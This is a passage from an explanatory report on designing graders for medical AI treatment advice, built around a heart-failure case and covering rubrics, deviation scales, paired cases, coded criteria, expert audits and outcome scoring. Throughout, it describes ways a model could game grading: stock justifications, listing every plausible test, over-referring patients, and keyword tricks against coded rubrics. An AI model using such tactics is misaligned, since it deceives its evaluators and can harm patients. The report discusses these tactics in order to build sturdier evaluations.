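The physician's plan with its reasons scored 24% on the original rubric, far behind the guideline plan. It gets full marks with the rewritten lines, but this proves little because whoever rewrote them already knew the right answer. The gap between the two versions of the physician's plan is more informative. Both make the same drug changes, but the version with real reasons now scores 23 points more than the version with a stock sentence, up from 4 points on the original rubric.

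That gap depends on a strict grader. The version with only a stock sentence does switch the woman to once-daily metoprolol, which suits someone who misses pills. A lenient grader might award it the 8 points even though it never mentions her missed doses, raising its total from 2 to 10. Requiring the answer to explain how the dosing accounts for her missed pills would make this mistake less likely.

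The penalty is easy to avoid because the line checks only whether an answer gives a true reason, not whether that reason is sufficient. The guideline plan avoids it by citing the swelling, and an answer that lowered the dose because of her vitamin D deficiency would avoid it too, since both facts are in her record. The stock sentence also keeps its 3 points until the physician deletes the line that rewards it.

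The main drawback is that a physician who has not noticed the prescribing cascade cannot write a criterion about it. Wording such as "diltiazem or another cause that her record supports" would allow other sound reasons, but the grader would then have to judge the reason. Farrow and colleagues found that graders differ less when they know which fact to look for, which favours naming the fact in the criterion. But models trained on criteria that name the drug might learn to blame a drug whenever a patient's feet swell.

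#### Leaving a criterion out

A simpler change is to let the grader mark a criterion "not applicable", as the nurses in the Australian study could. *Lessons learned in the development of process quality indicators for cancer care* gives the example of aspirin after a heart attack, which a physician should withhold from patients who are allergic to it. The evaluator can leave such patients out of the calculation, but the physician then gets no credit for spotting the allergy. Suppose a physician treats eight of ten patients well, including one with an allergy who rightly gets no aspirin. Counting that patient as a success gives a score of 80%, while leaving the patient out gives seven of nine, or 78%.

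The original heart-failure rubric shows the same limitation. If the grader left out both furosemide lines, 20 points would remain. The guideline plan would score 13 (65%) and the physician's plan with its reasons 12 (60%). The physician's plan would no longer lose points for the lower dose, but it would still earn nothing for finding the cause of the swelling. A model could also exploit the option to leave lines out if the grader accepted a stock justification for doing so.

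Another approach is to tolerate some exceptions without examining them. *Creation of a synthetic indicator of quality of care* describes a primary care score that gives full marks at 80% compliance, so that physicians can make exceptions for particular patients. If a benchmark did the same across its cases, a model that made careless mistakes in a fifth of them would get the same full marks as one that departed from guidelines in as many cases for good reasons.

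### Scales with room for acceptable alternatives

The four-point scale that Bergamaschi and colleagues built makes room for alternatives in its top level:

| Level | Description |
|---|---|
| Adherent / acceptable | Matches the recommendation or makes another clinically appropriate choice, such as an equivalent drug from the same class |
| Minor deviation | Suboptimal but safe, such as leaving out routine monitoring |
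| Moderate deviation | A significant omission or poor choice, without immediate risk of severe harm |
| Major deviation | A contraindicated treatment, an unsafe dose or a missed life-threatening warning sign |

The grader, Gemini 3.8 Flash, summarises the key actions in the reference answer and the plan, lists the important differences, and then works through the levels from worst to best. Its instructions allow many harmless differences, but they do not let it use outside clinical opinion to override the reference's severity classification, care setting or treatment thresholds. The "Acceptable" level therefore covers equivalent treatments more clearly than it covers a plan that contradicts the reference because of something unusual about the patient.

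For the woman with heart failure, the rating would depend on the reference. Under the instructions, continuing a drug that the reference identifies as causing or worsening the problem is a moderate deviation. If the reference named diltiazem as such a drug, a plan that kept it would lose marks. If the reference only called for more furosemide, the physician's lower dose would probably count as a deviation.

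#### How well the grader matched physicians

The team compared the grader's ratings of 200 AI-written plans with physicians' ratings:

| Grader's rating | Physician: adherent | Physician: minor | Physician: moderate | Physician: major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adherent | 150 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Minor deviation | 3 | 16 | 1 | 0 |
| Moderate deviation | 5 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Major deviation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

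The grader's rating exactly matched the physicians' for 178 of the 200 plans, or 89%. But a grader that rated every plan "adherent" would have matched the physicians on 158 plans, or 79%. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 0.67. The grader passed 13 of the 42 plans that physicians marked down. It marked down only 8 of the 158 that physicians accepted, five of them by two levels. Those eight matter most here because some may have been acceptable alternatives that the grader did not recognise.

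The grader and physicians would probably agree less on new plans. The physicians saw an earlier version of the grader's rating before they confirmed or corrected it, which may have influenced them. The team also used the same 200 plans to adjust the grader's instructions and to measure agreement. Physicians rated only one plan a major deviation, so the test provides almost no evidence about how the grader handles dangerous advice.

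A further check suggests that stock justifications would do little to raise a rating on this scale. When the team added narrative wording that more than doubled the length of the plans, 96% of the ratings stayed the same, and when it removed bracketed explanations and boilerplate, 97% did. Real explanations therefore seldom affected the rating either. Most of the plans already followed the reference, so they needed little justification. The same test would be more informative on plans that depart from the reference.

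#### Changing the reference with the country or the date

Bergamaschi and colleagues also generated cases in which the right answer depends on where the patient lives or on a recent revision to guidance. The regional set has 731 pairs, each placing the same patient in the United States and in another country whose recommendations differ. The revision set has 630 cases. For both sets, the grader's instructions include the specific difference.

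Seven Gemini models scored 11.1 percentage points lower on average on the international versions than on the US ones. Supplying the reference text for the right region raised scores on the international versions by 18.9 points and narrowed the gap to 5.4 points. Where guidance had been updated, the models followed the current recommendation in 70.9% of cases without the revised text, and supplying it raised this by 15 points.

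When the researchers supplied the other region's text instead, the models scored lower than they did with no text. The question stated the patient's country, which justified departing from the supplied text, but the models often failed to act on it. This is some of the most direct evidence that models follow a document when they should not. However, the team had not yet checked the grader against physicians on these two sets.

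Once developers have built such a system, they can produce cases with little extra effort. The team generated 32,621 cases from US reference texts alone, though specialists did not review each one. The system also covers only the exceptions in its sources, because it flags any clinical logic that they do not contain.

A model could inflate its score by listing every plausible test and precaution, and the team acknowledges that grading against detailed guidance may reward such answers. It could also do so by referring too many patients, since the instructions excuse many missing later steps once a plan sends the patient to hospital or urgently to a specialist. The grader penalises unnecessary admission only when the reference explicitly calls for outpatient care.

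### Pairs of cases that differ in one fact

Pairs of cases like those in the proposed test of rubrics can also grade a model's advice. The model sees the woman's case once with the swelling after diltiazem and once with the swelling before it, and earns credit only if its advice is right both times:

| Model's advice | Right when diltiazem came first | Right when swelling came first | Credit for the pair |
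|---|---|---|---|
| Raises furosemide both times | No | Yes | No |
| Lowers it both times, with a stock justification | Yes | No | No |
| Lowers it both times and blames diltiazem | Yes | No | No |
| Lowers it only when diltiazem came first | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A stock justification cannot earn credit here because it fits both versions equally well. The grader does not need to judge the reason and can instead check whether the advice changes between versions, which shows whether the model used the fact.

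The woman's low potassium is a reason to give less furosemide in both versions of the case, so a lower dose might still be defensible in the version where the swelling came first. The physician writing the pair would have to give her a normal potassium level in both versions so that only the timing of the swelling determines the dose.

#### Existing medical pairs

Most medical benchmarks of this kind test diagnosis rather than treatment. For *MamaBench* (2026), three medical specialists wrote 217 pairs of cases about mothers and children. The two cases in each pair differ by the smallest edit that would change the diagnosis, such as a different symptom, a new risk factor or a change in timing. *MedEinst* (2026) has 5,383 pairs derived from an existing dataset. Four physicians reviewed a sample of 1,500 pairs and judged 96.1% of them valid.

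The closest match for treatment is CondMedQA, a set of 100 questions from *Condition-Gated Reasoning for Context-Dependent Biomedical Question Answering* (2026). Each question includes a condition, such as pregnancy or another illness, that changes the usual answer. In one question about depression, the right drug is bupropion if the patient has the condition and sertraline otherwise. A developer could ask each question with and without the condition and give credit only if both answers are correct. But the questions require only a short answer, so they don't test whether a model can explain its choice.

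#### Reading a pair score

A model usually scores well below its single-case accuracy when it has to diagnose both the original and altered versions of a case correctly, and much of that drop can occur simply because it has two chances to err. *MamaReason* (2026) reports that a model trained with reinforcement learning correctly diagnosed 82.9% of original cases and 73.3% of altered ones, but got both right in 63.6% of 217 pairs. If its errors on the two versions were independent, it would be expected to get both right in 60.8% of pairs (0.829 × 0.733). The reported rate is slightly higher, so the drop alone doesn't show that the model gave the same diagnosis after the case was altered.

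*SUP-MIMIC* (2026) offers stronger evidence of inconsistency. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 0.68 on single cases to 0.37 on pairs, and Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 0.58 to 0.20. If mistakes were independent and equally common on both cases in a pair, the pair scores would have been 0.46 and 0.34. A model that tends to give both patients the same answer will score lower than that, and the study found that models were biased towards rejecting the diagnosis. Both models are old, so these figures may not apply to current ones.

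Counting repeated advice separately would distinguish a model that ignores the deciding fact from one that makes some other mistake on the altered case.

#### Cost and shortcuts

Software can write the altered cases, but someone has to check them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gives a valid example in which raising a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg doubles the correct starting dose of heparin from 1,500 to 3,000 units. In an invalid example, changing a 24-year-old man to a woman left the correct answer the same, yet an automated judge gave the change 5 out of 5 for plausibility. A plausible change may not affect treatment, and a benchmark with many such invalid cases would penalise models for correctly giving the same advice in both versions.

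Pairs can also test whether a model acts on a patient's preferences or only mentions them. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) required models to report separately whether they had acknowledged the patient's values and whether those values had influenced the recommendation. A model can claim this influence without changing its advice, but removing the preference and asking again would test the claim.

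A model trained on pairs could learn that any unusual detail calls for an unusual answer. To prevent this, developers could add a third version in which only an irrelevant detail changes and the advice should stay the same. For example, the woman might still take diltiazem but have a different vitamin D level. The third version would make each case more expensive, but it would catch a model that reacts to every change.

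### Criteria that run as code

*ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) proposes turning rubrics into short computer programs. A language model writes the program once, and the program then scores every answer without a model grader. The program can contain branches, so some checks apply only to certain patients. In the paper's example, a question that mentions a penicillin allergy activates a branch that rewards other antibiotics and penalises recommending amoxicillin without a warning. A rubric could handle the heart-failure case the same way, with one branch for swelling that began after diltiazem and another for swelling that began before it.

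The programs written by Gemini 3.5 Flash ran about 192 times as fast as a model grader. A program also scores the same answer the same way every time, and physicians and developers can inspect and correct its rules.

But the programs did poorly on medical answers. Dhole and colleagues tested how often each method scored a physician's answer from HealthBench above one that a model had written for a mismatched rubric. Guessing would do so half the time. The best program did so in 53% of cases, and the other eight ranged from 40% to 52%. A model grader using the written rubric reached 52%, and GPT-5.5 judging the answers directly reached 64%. Giving the programs access to language-processing tools did not reliably help.

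This doesn't rule out the idea, because the test used a few general criteria for the whole benchmark. Conditional criteria written for one patient might be easier to turn into code, but Dhole and colleagues did not test those. They also found mistakes in the programs. One program set the maximum accuracy score at 20 points, although its checks added up to only 19.

Explicit rules are also easier to exploit, as Dhole and colleagues warn. Suppose a program awards points if "diltiazem" and "swelling" appear in the same sentence. An answer could earn those points by stating that diltiazem did not cause the swelling. Checking for "not" would catch this sentence but would miss some other denials.

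Code also needs reliable facts about the patient. *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (2026), which turns guidelines from England's health guidance body into executable rules, stresses the difference between conditions that are absent, unknown or explicitly ruled out. If the woman's record doesn't mention earlier swelling, a program should not assume there was none, but could instead give an answer credit for including a question about it.

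Code might be the best way to check whether the reason given for a departure is true, which HealthBench's grader often cannot do. A program could look up in a structured record when the patient started diltiazem and when the swelling began, and a model grader could then judge whether the answer used those dates correctly. A physician would still have to decide in advance which facts are enough to justify the departure.

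### Expert audits of stated reasons

A developer can have experts review a model's departures after it makes them, instead of trying to foresee every exception. Stephen Persell and colleagues at Northwestern University in Chicago tried this kind of review with physicians. Software alerted the physicians when a patient's care did not meet one of 16 quality measures, and they could record a medical reason for the exception. Other physicians then judged whether the reason was appropriate.

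*Medical exceptions to quality measures are usually justified* (Global Family Doctor, 2010) reports that physicians recorded 650 exceptions in seven months, 36 of them without any medical reason. Reviewers judged 93.6% of the remaining 614 appropriate, 3.1% inappropriate and 3.3% uncertain. They rejected 10.8% of the exceptions for diabetes, compared with 0.6% of those for preventive services, so auditors could save time by concentrating on areas where poor reasons are more common.

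Not all of these exceptions were departures from guidelines. According to Cardiovascular Business' *AIM*, in 78 cases the physician recorded that the patient didn't have the diagnosis that had triggered the alert, so the recommendation didn't apply.

The 93.6% is far above the 20% break-even point in the earlier example of a grader that examines each reason, so when physicians record a specific reason, it makes sense to examine their exceptions instead of rejecting them all. The figure is weak evidence about language models, because these physicians chose which exceptions to record and had no financial reason to invent one, whereas a model in training earns reward for any reason the grader accepts.

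#### What happens when exceptions pay

Evidence from Britain suggests that an incentive to misuse exceptions does not always lead to widespread abuse. Under the Quality and Outcomes Framework, general practices earn money for meeting targets and can exclude patients for whom a target is unsuitable. *The equity dimension in evaluations of the quality and outcomes framework* quotes a study that found low rates of exclusion and "little evidence of widespread gaming". *Creation of a synthetic indicator of quality of care* notes that auditors checked randomly chosen doctors and some they suspected of fraud. The risk of an audit may have discouraged abuse, and so may professional standards, which a language model does not share.

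#### The cost and reliability of reviewers

In Persell and colleagues' study, each review took less than five minutes, but the reviewers had to examine 65 exceptions for every change in a patient's care, which is up to about five and a half hours of expert time per change. That workload is reasonable for a benchmark. If a model departed from guidelines in 500 answers, experts could review them all in about 42 hours at the same speed. But a training run with 12,500 questions and 16 answers to each produces 200,000 answers, and reviewing even a tenth of them would take nearly 1,700 hours. For training, developers could audit a random sample and use the results to correct the criteria or the grader.

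Experts make mistakes too. *Removing anonymity protection and utilization review decisions* examined how reviewers for Taiwan's national health insurance judged physicians' claims, before and after the reviewers had to sign their decisions:

| Inappropriate decisions, share of 695 cases | Anonymous, 2016 | Signed, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 11.08% | 2.59% |
| Too lenient | 4.03% | 12.81% |
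| Total | 15.11% | 15.40% |

The total number of mistakes barely changed, but most were too harsh in the first year and too lenient in the second. Something else may have changed in that time, but the result suggests that the conditions of an audit can affect which departures pass. For example, reviewers who work for a model's developer might be more lenient than independent ones. A developer could measure this by giving both groups the same departures, including some that specialists already know to be unsound.

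Appeals are a form of audit that takes less work. *From exception to insight* studies a national quality programme in which managers can appeal individual results, for example because a patient declined a procedure or arrived too late for it. A benchmark could also let developers appeal individual verdicts. But developers have no reason to appeal when a bad answer scores too high, so appeals alone would raise scores even if graders erred equally often in both directions. The benchmark would therefore also need to check successful answers at random.

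### Scoring against patient outcomes

All these designs still rely on someone's opinion of what the right treatment is. Kaul and Khurshid argue that developers should instead evaluate medical AI against what happened to real patients. From 4,609 clinical evaluations, they examined 789 studies of language models that nominally involved treatment planning. About 89% of these relied on guidelines or human opinion, and only 16 were reusable treatment benchmarks that used real outcomes.

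One proposal is to ask models to predict the results of completed randomised trials. A model might estimate how much a drug reduces hospital admissions, and its score would depend on how close it came to the trial's result. A stock justification would not improve the score, which depends only on the estimate. The developer would have to make sure the result was not in the model's training data.

When no trial exists, Kaul and Khurshid suggest target trial emulation, which uses existing patient records to imitate one. For the heart-failure case, researchers could find patients whose feet swelled after they started diltiazem. They would compare those whose physicians stopped the drug with those whose physicians prescribed more diuretic, following both groups from the date of that decision. If the patients taken off diltiazem did better, this would support rewarding the physician's plan even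 if no guideline mentioned it.

The two groups might differ in other ways, though. Physicians may prescribe more diuretic to patients with worse heart failure, who would do worse under either treatment. Researchers can adjust for recorded differences, but not for ones that only the physician noticed.

#### The outcome nobody sees

Each patient receives one treatment at a time, so nobody sees how the patient would have done on a different one. A benchmark that scored each answer by what happened to the patient would therefore partly reward luck.

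Trials avoid this problem by comparing groups, but they mainly measure average effects. A justified departure often concerns a patient who differs from the average. Suppose a drug prevents 10 hospital admissions per 100 people in 90% of patients and causes 10 extra per 100 in the other 10%. The trial would show 8 fewer admissions per 100 patients overall. Scoring answers against that average would penalise a model for withholding the drug from patients whom the drug harms.

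Kaul and Khurshid acknowledge this limitation but reply that researchers can use data on individual trial participants to study subgroups and, with stronger assumptions, individuals. But a subgroup has to be large enough to study, and many trials exclude frail patients with several illnesses, for whom departures from guidelines may be most important. Kaul and Khurshid also respond to the objection that trials can be too small or lose participants. They answer that a model could learn to predict how a trial's design affects its result.

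Some effects are easier to check in a single patient. If the woman's swelling went down when she stopped diltiazem and returned when she took it again, the drug would be the likely cause. Her physician changed several medicines in the same plan, which makes their effects harder to separate. Stopping and restarting a drug also works as a test only for problems that appear quickly and can be reversed, so it cannot show whether leaving out a heart failure drug shortened her life.
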